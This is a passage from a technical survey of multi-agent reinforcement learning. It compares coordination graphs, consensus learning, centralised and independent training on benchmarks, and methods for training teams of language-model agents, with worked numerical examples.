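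Designers often don't know which agents the graph should connect. Guestrin, Venkataraman and Koller (2002), in *Context-Specific Multiagent Coordination and Planning with Factored MDPs*, use rules to change the graph with the state. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to infer the graph, and report that their method also overcomes the penalty for attacking alone. *Context-Aware Sparse Deep Coordination Graphs* (2021) adapts the graph to the situation and keeps it sparse, so agents send fewer messages.

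Another successor, *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (2022), combines the local terms non-linearly instead of just adding them. This lets a graph represent more kinds of teamwork, but max-plus relies on the sum, so the agents need another way to find the best joint action. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns agents that choose in sequence, each knowing some of the others' choices. Agents choose in much the same way when variable elimination sends its return messages.

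*Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the graph for credit assignment. Its critic gives each agent a value in which an action's influence fades as it spreads across the graph, and its agents learn which messages are worth sending. On firefighting, graph colouring and two radio-power tasks, the method raised average reward by up to 11% over purely local or purely global critics.

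### Adding neighbours' values to one's own

Agents can also use messages to learn, and then act without consulting anyone. Schneider, Wong and colleagues (1999), in *Distributed Value Functions*, let each agent tell its neighbours how valuable it considers the state it has reached. As Kok and Vlassis write the rule, an agent adds a weighted share of these values to its own estimate:

$$Q_i(s_i,a_i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s_i,a_i) + \alpha\Big[\,r_i + \gamma \sum_{j \in \{i\}\cup\Gamma(i)} w_{ij} \max_{a'_j} Q_j(s'_j,a'_j)\Big]$$

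Each agent commonly splits its value equally between itself and its neighbours. On a long chain, every share is one third. Information about a reward spreads one link per step, so agents eventually estimate a weighted sum of the whole network's future rewards. But the weights fall quickly with distance. Along the direct path between agents five links apart, the reward shrinks by a factor of 3^5 = 243, before discounting.

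The rule shares future values but not immediate rewards. A one-state game has no future values to share, so the rule reduces to independent learning, and agents in the resource game would still settle at eight users. Each agent also estimates values only for its own actions, so the problem of shadowed equilibria remains. On the sensor task, distributed value functions earned 17.0 per episode, well above the independent learners but below every version of sparse cooperative Q-learning.

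Guestrin and colleagues' planner also outperformed this method on their computer networks, even when its agents didn't communicate while acting. They call the comparison without communication fair, but their planner had a model of how the machines behaved, while agents using the other method had to learn that behavior in 10,000 iterations.

### Agreeing on the team's average reward

*Consensus* methods are designed to weight all agents' rewards equally. Every agent repeatedly moves its estimates towards its neighbours' estimates, until all of them approximate the value of the team's mean reward. Maximising the mean also maximises the sum, so the agents have a shared objective without anyone having to gather their individual rewards in one place.

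Kar, Moura and Poor (2012), in *QD-Learning*, add a consensus term to Q-learning. Written for rewards instead of the costs they use, the update is

$$Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) \leftarrow Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) - \beta \sum_{j\in\Gamma(i)} \big[Q_i(s,\mathbf{a}) - Q_j(s,\mathbf{a})\big] + \alpha\big[\,r_i + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_i(s',\mathbf{a}') - Q_i(s,\mathbf{a})\,\big]$$

Suppose two agents in a one-state game receive 10 and 0 for the same joint action. If β equals α, their estimates settle at 6.7 and 3.3, because each agent's own reward keeps pulling its estimate away from the mean of 5. If β is ten times α, the estimates settle at about 5.2 and 4.8. For both estimates to reach exactly 5, both rates have to shrink over time, with α shrinking faster so that β/α grows without limit.

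Every agent's Q-values converge with probability 1 to the optimal values for the mean reward if every agent sees the full state and the joint action, the team keeps trying every joint action in every state, and the network is connected on average. The network may be disconnected at every moment and still meet this last condition.

This strong guarantee comes with two drawbacks. Each agent needs a table over joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents, a problem independent learners avoid. A remote controller also picks the actions, so only the learning is decentralised.

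Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, let agents choose for themselves. Each agent has its own policy and a critic with parameters ω_i, which estimates the value of joint actions for the mean reward. At every step it does three things:

1. It corrects its critic using its own reward: $\tilde\omega_i = \omega_i + \beta\,\delta_i\,\nabla Q(s,\mathbf{a};\omega_i)$. The error is $\delta_i = r_i - \mu_i + Q(s',\mathbf{a}';\omega_i) - Q(s,\mathbf{a};\omega_i)$, where μ_i is a running average of the agent's reward. (The objective here is average reward per step, without discounting.)
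2. It averages its critic with its neighbours' critics: $\omega_i \leftarrow \sum_j c_{ij}\,\tilde\omega_j$.
3. It makes its last action more likely if the critic rates the joint action above the average over its own possible actions, with the teammates' actions held fixed.

The agents can set the weights c_ij locally. In one standard scheme, the weight on a link is 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of the two agents' neighbour counts, and each agent puts the remaining weight on its own estimate. In a chain of three agents, each link then has a weight of 1/3. Estimates of 9, 0 and 0 become 6, 3 and 0 after one round and 5, 3 and 1 after two, and all three approach 3 with further rounds.

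The comparison in the third step serves as a difference reward, with an average action as the default. In the resource game, an accurate critic would make a fifth user less likely to join, because joining would lower the team's mean reward. The agents exchange critic parameters but never their rewards.

Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for critics that are linear in fixed features of the state and joint action. If the policies stay fixed, all the critics converge to the parameters that a central learner with access to every reward would find. If the policies also change, but much more slowly than the critics, the policies converge near a local optimum of the global objective, provided the features can represent the values well. Consensus thus removes the conflict of interest, but agents can still fail to coordinate, and a team in the climbing game can still end up at (b, b).

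The agents also have to see the full state and everyone's actions. Despite the paper's title, Jiang and colleagues put the method in a separate "networked agent" class rather than counting it as fully decentralised.

Recent work extends the idea beyond linear critics. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) averages the parameters of neural-network critics between neighbours, including in games with opponents. The 2018 proof doesn't cover these critics, because their learning rule can diverge even for a single agent when the network is non-linear. In *Nonparametric Bellman Mappings for Value Iteration in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Akiyama and Slavakis let each agent choose its own features and share more than its Q-value estimates with its neighbours.

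### Lost, late and false messages

Both consensus proofs allow for only certain kinds of message loss. Kar and colleagues assume that failures at different times are independent, although several links may fail together. A robot that drives behind a wall and loses contact for a minute breaks this assumption. Zhang and colleagues assume that, given what has happened so far, whether a message gets through does not depend on the rewards. Their weights must also balance on average. If agent A hears B more often than B hears A, and nothing corrects for it, B's reward counts for more than A's and the team maximises the wrong total.

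Neither proof covers messages that arrive late, since both updates use the neighbours' current estimates. Delay can also lead agents to choose a worse joint action. Suppose the agents in the chain game must act after one round of max-plus. Agent 2 has heard from both neighbours and plays 1. Agent 1 has heard only about its own pair, so it compares 4 with 3 and plays 0, and the team earns 5 instead of 8.

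False reports are more damaging. If agent 1 claims that its pair earns 9 when both play 0, agent 2 compares 10 with 8, so the whole chain plays 0. Agent 1's pair then earns 4 instead of 3, but the team's total falls from 8 to 5.

Zhang and colleagues list robustness against malicious attacks among the advantages of having no central controller. An attacker can't disable the team by taking out one machine, but the convergence proof of Kar and colleagues assumes that every agent follows the algorithm. Suppose an honest agent receives 10 while its only neighbour always reports 100. Under their update, the honest agent's estimate settles at (10α + 100β)/(α + β), which approaches 100 as β/α grows. The proof requires β/α to grow without limit so that honest agents agree on the mean, but this also lets one agent that always reports the same false value determine everyone's estimate.

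## How much is lost by training without a central learner?

Agents that coordinate by sending messages need working communication links whenever they act. With centralised training and decentralised execution, agents share information only while they learn, often in a simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this approach a design principle rather than a single algorithm, and methods differ in how they use the central information. A central learner can use what an agent's teammates saw and did, and it can help work out how much of a shared reward was due to that agent.

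### Building a team value from individual values

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, represent the team's value as a sum of one value per agent:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

Here h_i is what agent i has observed and done so far. Training applies Q-learning to the whole sum, using the shared reward r:

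$$\delta = r + \gamma \sum_i \max_{a'_i} Q_i(h'_i,a'_i) \;-\; \sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

Each agent's network then adjusts its own value to reduce this common error. Unlike Q-decomposition, the method doesn't need a separate reward for each agent. The sum of maxima is also not a problem here, because each Q_i depends only on agent i's own action, so all the agents can reach their maxima at once. After training, each agent picks the action with its own highest Q_i, and together these actions maximise the sum.

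Suppose agent 1 values its action at 2, agent 2 values its action at 10, and the team earns 13 in a game with one state. The error is the reward minus the sum of the agents' values, or 13 − 12 = 1. If agent 2 had instead taken an action it values at 0 and the team had earned 3, the error would still be 1. Agent 1 learns the same thing in both cases because agent 2's value accounts for the difference in reward. An independent learner would receive 13 in one case and 3 in the other for taking the same action.

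QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the sum with a neural network. The network can combine the agents' values in any way, as long as the team value never falls when one agent's value rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

The network that combines the agents' values has non-negative weights, so the joint value never falls when one agent's value rises, and each agent can still act on its own maximum. For example, two robots might earn 1 if both push a box and 0 otherwise. No sum of separate values for each robot fits these payoffs exactly, because the value of pushing depends on whether the partner pushes. If each robot values pushing at 1 and not pushing at 0, the rule max(0, Q_1 + Q_2 − 1) fits the payoffs exactly, and its result never falls when either value rises.

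The climbing game is harder. If both agents play at random, the sum that best fits the payoffs values each joint action at its row average plus its column average, minus the overall average of −3.4. True payoffs are in brackets.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | −9.2 (11) | −10.6 (−30) | 0.8 (0) |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | −8.6 (−30) | −9.9 (7) | 1.4 (6) |
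| **Agent 1 plays c** | −1.2 (0) | −2.6 (0) | 8.8 (5) |

Both agents choose c and earn 5 instead of 11. They rank their actions as independent learners would, by average reward against a random partner. Atif and Atif make the point more generally that sums in effect average over the partners' actions, weighting each action by how often it appears in the data.

QMIX can't represent this game either, because its team value never falls when Q_1 rises, so it has to rank agent 1's actions in the same order whatever agent 2 does. In this game, agent 1's best action is a if agent 2 plays a, and b if agent 2 plays b.

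### Central critics and local rewards

Policy-gradient methods that use central information give it to the critic. In independent PPO, a critic estimates future reward from one agent's observations. MAPPO uses the same learning rule, but its critic takes the full state as input. The critic in MADDPG also takes all agents' actions.

COMA, which Foerster and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses a central critic for credit assignment. It compares the value of the joint action with the average value over agent i's own possible actions, while the teammates' actions stay fixed:

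$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i)\, Q(s,a'_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

This is close to a difference reward whose default is the agent's average action. In the climbing game, agent 1 gets a credit of 17.3 for playing a when its partner also plays a. But when its partner plays at random, its average credit is −2.9 for a and 5.1 for c. COMA therefore also starts by pushing the agents towards c.

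*Locality Matters* (Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz, 2022) presents LOMAQ, which brings individual rewards into central training. It learns a value for each small group of agents from that group's reward, rather than one value for the whole team. Each group's value can also depend on neighbouring agents, and it must never fall when any agent's own value rises. An agent's own value therefore reflects how its actions affect its neighbours' rewards, and the agent can still act alone. If only a global reward is available, LOMAQ can learn to split it. In a test with two agents and one landmark worth 1, a split into purely individual parts wrongly predicted a reward of 2 when both agents stood on the landmark. Adding a part that depended on both agents corrected the error.

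### What the early comparisons found

Sunehag and colleagues tested value decomposition on seven two-player tasks in small mazes, where each player sees only a few squares around it. In Switch, the players have to pass each other in narrow corridors. In Fetch, they earn 3 points for picking up an object and 5 for bringing it back, and do best by taking turns. In Checkers, one player earns ten times as much per apple as the other, so the player who earns less should clear away the lemons and leave the apples for its teammate. Over ten runs of 50,000 episodes per task, value decomposition clearly outperformed independent Q-learners that received the team reward.

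It also outperformed a single learner that controlled both players. That learner often ended up with one active player and one "lazy" one. Once one player had a useful policy, the other's exploration mostly interfered with it, so training discouraged the second player from doing anything. The 2017 result is therefore evidence for splitting up the team's value rather than for centralising as much as possible.

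*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reported that independent PPO could match or beat central methods in StarCraft battles. The table gives median win rates after 10 million steps on five maps.

| Map | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80% | 0% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60% | 9% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90% | 80% |
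| 3m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 2m_vs_1z | 100% | 100% |

Independent PPO also beat QMIX on the first three maps, which are among the hardest. The reason seems to be PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than 20% in one update. Without clipping of the policy or the critic, the agents did badly on all six maps that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested. A lower learning rate didn't have the same benefit as clipping. The researchers suggest that clipping prevents occasional disastrous updates, which would make each agent's behavior more stable while the others learn.

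Besides the climbing and penalty games, Papoudakis and colleagues ran their nine algorithms on 19 larger tasks. Here are the returns on eight of these, averaged over five runs. Higher is better.

| Task | Independent PPO | MAPPO | Independent Q-learning | Value decomposition | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Listener | −13.1 | −10.7 | −18.4 | −16.0 | −11.6 |
| StarCraft, corridor | 18.0 | 17.1 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 16.5 |
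| StarCraft, MMM2 | 11.4 | 17.8 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| StarCraft, 3s_vs_5z | 19.4 | 18.2 | 21.2 | 19.0 | 16.0 |
| Foraging, 10×10 grid, 3 agents | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Foraging, 15×15 grid, 4 agents | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Warehouse, tiny, 2 robots | 20.2 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Warehouse, tiny, 4 robots | 31.8 | 49.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

(The larger foraging task shown here has five food items.) Independent PPO and MAPPO are the fairest pair to compare because they differ mainly in the critic's input. Across all 19 tasks, MAPPO clearly outperformed independent PPO on four: two StarCraft maps and both four-robot warehouse tasks. They performed about equally on most of the others.

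The choice of algorithm often mattered more than central training. In the warehouses, robots earn a reward only when they complete a delivery, and all three Q-learning methods learned almost nothing there, with or without a central learner. Comparing only QMIX with independent PPO would therefore make central training look very harmful in the warehouses, while comparing only MAPPO with independent Q-learning would make it look essential.

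### Newer benchmarks

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 still show no overall winner. *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) introduces a battle simulator in which each unit sees only a fan-shaped area in front of it. Independent PPO beat MAPPO in three of eight scenarios, while QMIX beat independent Q-learning in several. Lee and colleagues conclude that the value of a central critic depends on what the agents can't see and on what state information the critic receives in training.

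In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) measured both the agents' return and how they coordinated. In a foraging task where two agents have to lift food together, independent Q-learning had a return of 0.994 and MAPPO 0.984. The independent learners also made 65% fewer failed attempts to lift food and collected it 16% faster. With three agents that saw only part of the grid, MAPPO did better than independent PPO.

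Methods with similar returns can behave very differently. Cardei and colleagues also built a task in which agents divide jobs among themselves, and an agent loses a turn if a closer teammate picks the same job. Of 121 pairs of methods whose returns differed by at most 1%, 38 differed at least twofold in how often agents lost turns. Even with a penalty for clashes, independent Q-learners clashed nearly twice as often as QMIX agents (a rate of 0.23 compared with 0.12). The penalty reduced clashes by 4 to 22%, depending on the method, but changed each method's return by less than 0.4%. A benchmark that reports only returns could therefore miss an improvement in coordination from central training, though it's debatable how much that matters if the global objective hardly changes.

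Atif and Atif used a predator-prey game to test whether central learning helps agents whose speed and stamina limit what they can do alone. Playing as predators or as prey, the central learners, which share a table of joint-action values, did significantly worse than independent Q-learners in 22 of 24 comparisons on the small grid and in all 24 on the large one. On the small grid, training five times longer roughly doubled the gap between the methods when each played against itself.

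The study also shows how tie-breaking rules can make such tests misleading. In the usual implementation, an independent learner that rates several actions equally takes the first one on its list, while the central learner picks among them at random. With these defaults, games on the large grid between two independently trained teams ended sooner than games between two centrally trained teams in five of six settings. When both methods broke ties at random, the centrally trained games ended sooner in five settings. Always taking the first action means the agents all tend to move right, which gives them an accidental convention.

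Ties were common because the agents had seen only 40 to 58% of the possible states on the large grid, compared with 92 to 99% on the small one. Atif and Atif recommend checking that trained agents beat random ones, measuring how often an agent's top-rated action is one it has never tried, and giving all methods the same tie-breaking rule. The agents on the large grid passed the first check, so that check alone isn't enough.

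These results are evidence against learning one big table of joint actions, a weak form of central training, but they provide little evidence about QMIX or MAPPO, which never have to try every joint action.

Central training can also require a lot of memory. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026) models an electricity market with many learning agents and finds that independent PPO gives results comparable to MAPPO's, although the mix of solar and offshore wind differs somewhat. MAPPO's memory use grew too fast with the number of agents, but independent PPO avoided this problem.

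### How independent are the independent learners?

In many "independent" baselines, the agents share one neural network, so these baselines aren't fully decentralised. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained their independent PPO agents this way, as did Papoudakis and colleagues for their scores in the table above.

With a shared network, every agent's experience trains the same weights, so each robot in a team of four learns from four robots' worth of data per time step. Each agent usually gets its identity number as an extra input, so the agents can still behave differently. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shared network makes better use of data, while separate networks let agents specialise but usually take longer to train.

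Papoudakis and colleagues tested their algorithms with and without parameter sharing. Sharing raised average returns in every environment except the matrix games. These average gains weren't statistically significant, but some gains on individual tasks were large, especially where rewards were rare. Robots that can't pool their experience will therefore probably score lower than the published results for independent PPO in tasks like the warehouse.

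A comparison between independent PPO and MAPPO usually measures only how much a better-informed critic helps. Agents trained without a central learner also lose the benefit of pooled experience, and most benchmarks don't measure that loss.

That second loss can even be a gain. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) trained teams made up of different types of agent. Separate networks did well, while one shared network did badly, apparently because it is hard for a single network to control several types of agent at once. The separately trained agents also worked well with teammates they had never met. The paper's explanation is that each agent had to keep adapting to changing partners during training, so it couldn't rely on arbitrary habits that only its own team shared. If that is right, non-stationarity helps agents that will later work with unfamiliar teammates.

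### Tuning can reverse the result

On the StarCraft map called corridor, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report an 80% win rate for independent PPO and 0% for MAPPO. In the benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues, the two methods earned returns of 18.0 and 17.1 on the same map, a difference well within the variation between runs. MAPPO's central critic therefore doesn't have to fail on this map.

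The 0% came from a different paper, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had adjusted their own method's settings, including the batch size and the network, from map to map. They also ran a version of their method with a central critic, which did substantially worse on several hard maps. Their result shows that a simple independent method can win these battles, but it is much weaker evidence that a central critic does harm.

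A second reversal favors independent learning. In the small warehouse with four robots, Papoudakis and colleagues report returns of 27.0 for MAPPO and 19.8 for independent PPO. Cardei and colleagues tested the two methods in a version of the same warehouse, also for 40 million steps and with five seeds. The MAPPO robots made 0.12 deliveries per episode, and the independent PPO robots made 2.7. The MAPPO robots hardly ever blocked each other, but only because they did very little. The reversal seems more likely to come from differences in settings than from anything basic about central critics.

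Even careful benchmarks have to make choices that favour some methods. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned each algorithm on one task per environment and kept those settings for the environment's other tasks. They also gave PPO and similar methods ten times as many samples as the Q-learning methods, which can reuse old data. The extra samples are reasonable if the simulator is fast, but a team of real robots might not be able to collect them. Atif and Atif didn't tune their learning parameters separately for each method.

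The choice of tasks matters just as much. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that independent PPO fails to overcome a shadowed equilibrium in a stag hunt, a game that penalises hunting alone. Since it does well in StarCraft, they infer that those battles don't pose this problem. They suggest this is because a battle unfolds over many steps, so units can solve a hard coordination problem as a series of easier ones.

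*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) argues that StarCraft and simulated football mostly reward skill at beating an opponent. It favors tasks without opponents in which agents must act at the same moment, such as pushing a heavy box together. On such tasks, many methods that lead on StarCraft and football did worse than standard ones. But the paper compared only centrally trained methods, so its results don't show how independent learners would do on these harder tasks.

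### Where a central learner makes a clear difference

Central training helps most when agents have to coordinate closely with teammates they can't see. In the warehouse, each robot sees a 3×3 area and can get stuck in a narrow aisle. With four robots in the tiny warehouse, a central critic raised PPO's return from 31.8 to 49.4. With two robots, which rarely block each other, it raised the return only from 20.2 to 21.2. The results were similar for A2C, a simpler policy-gradient method, whose return rose from 26.3 to 32.5 with four robots but only from 8.2 to 8.4 with two. When every agent can see everything, a central critic has no extra information about the state, and Papoudakis and colleagues found it made little difference.

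Q-learners seem to benefit from centralized training more often than PPO agents do. On the StarCraft map MMM2, value decomposition and QMIX earned returns of about 18.5, compared with 13.7 for independent Q-learning. Papoudakis and colleagues blame the outdated experience in the independent learners' replay memory, a problem that PPO largely avoids by learning only from recent experience. On 3s_vs_5z, however, independent Q-learning had the best average return of all nine algorithms.

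Large teams are another case, particularly when each agent mainly affects its neighbours. Zohar and colleagues tested LOMAQ with 15 agents on two tasks. In one, each agent balanced a pole on a cart, with springs joining neighbouring carts. In the other, each agent moved only within its own region, and the team tried to cover as many landmarks as possible. Independent Q-learners with individual rewards learned quickly but ended with a worse result because they ignored their effects on others. Central methods that used only the global reward learned slowly. LOMAQ learned faster than the central methods and ended with the best result.

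Their theory for a simpler, one-step problem suggests why local rewards help so much. The bound on the total loss from learning grows with the square root of the number of values to learn. For 15 agents with two actions each, that number is 30 if the problem splits into separate agents, and 32,768 if the learner treats the joint action as a whole. This makes the bound about 33 times higher for the joint learner, even without the extra noise in a global reward. Local rewards and central training both help here, so training only on the sum of the individual rewards discards useful information.

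The standard methods of central training don't reliably overcome shadowed equilibria, even though one might expect a central learner to help most there. If each run in the climbing game settled on a single joint action and the reported spreads are standard deviations, the results from Papoudakis and colleagues fit only one set of outcomes. In that set, independent Q-learning found the best joint action in two of five runs, COMA, value decomposition and QMIX each found it in one, and MAPPO and independent PPO found it in none. Five runs are too few to rank the methods, but they give no sign that central training solves the problem. The deep coordination graphs of Böhmer and colleagues do much better on tasks with such penalties, but the agents also exchange messages whenever they act.

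## Do these methods work for teams of language-model agents?

A team of language models can learn under the same framework as the agents in most benchmarks, although each model's move is a piece of text rather than a choice from a short list. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which each agent sees only its own observations. In the paper's coding task, one model writes a helper function in Python, and another writes the main function, which can call the helper.

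- The *state* includes the programming problem, the code so far, the results of any checks, and what the user wants.
- An *observation* is the prompt that one agent receives. Its policy can also use its earlier prompts and replies.
- An *action* is a whole reply.
- The *shared reward* scores the combined program, mainly by the share of tests it passes and whether the main function makes real use of the helper.

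A designer could instead treat each token (a word or part of one) as an action. The agent would then have far fewer actions to choose from, but a 200-token reply would take 200 steps, and half a line of code has no meaningful score.

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10^1035 possible 200-token replies, so no learner can store a Q-value for each one. Most of these methods use policy gradients instead. They also start from a pretrained model that already writes passable code, so they don't have to find good behavior from random play.

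Language models can also talk to each other, which can remove a shadowed equilibrium. Suppose agent 2 in the climbing game sees agent 1's choice before acting and has learned the best reply to each one. Agent 1 then earns 11 for a, 7 for b and 5 for c, so it learns to play a. Teams whose agents write in parallel to save time lose this advantage.

Liu and colleagues use a shared reward because a poor split into individual rewards can create a conflict. In their example, the team earns 10 if both agents play the first of two actions, 7 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. If each agent gets 5 of the 10, but the 7 is split into 6 for the agent that plays the second action and 1 for the other, then each agent gains by switching to the second action when the other plays the first. The deterministic equilibria therefore earn 7 instead of 10.

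### Scoring whole attempts against each other

Their method, multi-agent group relative policy optimisation (MAGRPO), extends a standard method for training a single language model, GRPO. It works like this:

1. Draw a task and give each agent its prompt.
2. Have every agent write G replies. The agents' first replies together form joint attempt 1, their second replies form attempt 2, and so on.
3. Score each joint attempt g to get a return R^(g). If the task has several turns, this is the sum of the rewards from the current turn onwards.
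4. Subtract the group's average:

$$\hat A^{(g)} = R^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} R^{(k)}$$

5. Make every agent's reply in attempt g more likely if this number is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size.

Suppose four attempts score 1, 3, 2 and 2. The average is 2, so both replies in the second attempt get a credit of +1, and both replies in the first get −1. If the helper function in the second attempt was useless and the main function worked anyway, the helper still gets +1, which is the usual problem with a shared reward.

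Liu and colleagues describe this as centralised training, but each agent's update uses only its own replies and the shared scores. The agents therefore don't have to exchange replies or weights, though they do have to work on the same tasks in step.

In the writing experiments, a team of two 1.7-billion-parameter models either summarised Reddit posts at two levels of detail or expanded a paper's abstract into an introduction. After training, the team reached 94.5% of the maximum return on summaries and 93.1% on introductions. A single untrained 4-billion-parameter model reached 36.7% and 44.9%, and took about three times as long.

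These returns are a poor measure of writing quality. The reward measures the texts' relative lengths, shared vocabulary and use of transition words, so a false summary could get full marks. The comparison with an untrained model also exaggerates the benefit of teamwork. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) later trained the single model as well, in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, and it scored 91.7% on summaries, compared with 93.5% for the MAGRPO team. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the reward. The team's main advantage was speed, at 1.8 seconds per response compared with 4.1 for the single model.

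The coding experiments are more informative because the programs have to run. The table shows the share of tests passed on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and on CoopHumanEval, which the researchers built from problems that divide naturally into parts.

| Team | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One 7-billion-parameter model, untrained | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| The same model, trained alone | 65.6% | 66.7% |
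| Two 3-billion-parameter models in parallel, untrained | 42.5% | 40.1% |
| The same two models after MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6% | 71.2% |
| The same two models after MAGRPO, with a second turn | 68.4% | 75.0% |

Training clearly taught the two small models to work together, but it is less certain whether they beat one larger model. The two-turn team got error reports that the single model didn't. The one-turn team did worse than the single model on HumanEval but led it by 4.5 points on CoopHumanEval. Most of the success rates reported for CoopHumanEval are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test set has about 16 problems and that the lead would be less than one problem.

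The trained agents divided the work in several ways. Sometimes the main function split the problem into parts and called the helper for each one. This was efficient, but the whole program failed if the helper was wrong. More often, the main agent added finishing touches to the helper's result or wrote its own backup version of the helper's code. The backup is a safe choice, rather like action c in the climbing game, but it means one agent does work its partner was supposed to do.

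### Does each agent need a central value estimate?

MAGRPO has no critic, so it needs many samples to estimate how good a situation is. In a conversation with several turns, it samples K joint replies at every turn and continues from each of them. With n agents and H turns, the number of replies to generate is

$$\frac{nK(K^H-1)}{K-1}$$

For two agents and K = 4, this is 8 replies for one turn, 40 for two turns and 680 for four. A method with a critic can learn from a single four-turn conversation, which takes 8 replies.

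In their 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues compared MAGRPO with two such methods. One gives each agent its own critic, which receives only that agent's conversation, while the other uses a central critic that receives all the conversations during training. Besides the writing and coding tasks, they used two four-turn building tasks in Minecraft, scored by how much the finished structure overlaps with the target. The results are averages over five runs.

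| Task | Turns | No critic (MAGRPO) | Separate critics | Central critic | One larger model, trained with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Introductions | 1 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| Code, tests passed | 2 | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 | 62.5 |
| Building letters | 4 | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 | 49.8 |
| Building a house under attack | 4 | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 | 55.9 |

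Separate critics were good enough for one-turn writing but failed on the longer tasks. The likely cause is non-stationarity, and in code, one wrong token can also ruin the whole program. MAGRPO eventually matched the central critic on code, but it took about 5,000 training steps to settle, while the central critic took about 2,000.

This gap is larger than the one Papoudakis and colleagues usually found between independent PPO and MAPPO. One possible reason is that the update rule in the 2026 paper has no clipping, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found essential to independent PPO. Clipping might have kept the separate critics stable, but the paper doesn't test this.

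A central critic doesn't always improve results. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a two-agent team in which a Reasoner writes a plan for a maths problem and an Actor writes the solution. The team solved 69.3% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark when trained with MAPPO, which uses a central critic, and 74.5% when trained with MAGRPO. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes central critics as resource-intensive and unstable for models of this size. On present evidence, I expect a central critic to be worth the extra resources mainly in tasks with several turns.

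### Does individual credit beat one common reward?

Chen and colleagues also replaced the critic's predictions with reruns in their method, C3. A team that communicates only through text can return to any earlier point if the record contains everything the agents read. C3 samples several messages that an agent could have written at that point and lets the rest of the team finish the task from each one. A message's credit is its average final reward minus the average for the alternatives. This is close to a difference reward whose default action is a typical message.

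Suppose the Reasoner writes two plans and the Actor tries each one four times. Plan A leads to three correct answers and plan B to one, so their credits are +0.5 and −0.5. Each of the Actor's solutions is compared only with the others for the same plan. The other three attempts at plan B failed, so the successful one gets a credit of 1 − 0 = +1. If MAGRPO scored that successful attempt against all eight, plan B and the solution would both get +0.5, even though the plan was bad.

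With five training runs per method and the same number of attempts per problem, C3 did best on the harder tests:

| Benchmark | MAPPO | MAGRPO | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 69.3% | 74.5% | 82.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3% | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| CMATH | 95.3% | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K | 92.9% | 93.4% | 93.4% |

These results come from replies limited to 512 tokens. With a 2,048-token limit and a different mix of benchmarks, C3 improved on the starting model by an average of 2.26 points and MAPPO by 1.17, with one trained model per method. Part of the large gap on MATH500 may therefore reflect how well each team learned to fit its solutions into 512 tokens.

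C3 may not extend easily to long chains of agents. Chen and colleagues tried four alternatives for the opening message, with four reruns each, and checked whether two halves of the reruns ranked the alternatives alike. The rank correlation was 0.64 for two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. It fell mainly because the opening message in the longest chain hardly affects the final answer. Crediting every message in a ten-agent chain this way would take about 770 messages per problem, compared with 10 for one ordinary run.

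An approach that takes less computation is to remove an agent and see what changes. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a Thinker, which writes some reasoning, and a Solver, which gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the Solver's score when it answers alone. With GRPO as the optimiser, this method beat a shared reward on MATH500 for all four models tested, but only by 1.0 to 2.2 points in single runs. In one test with a different optimiser, it scored 2.6 points lower than the shared reward.

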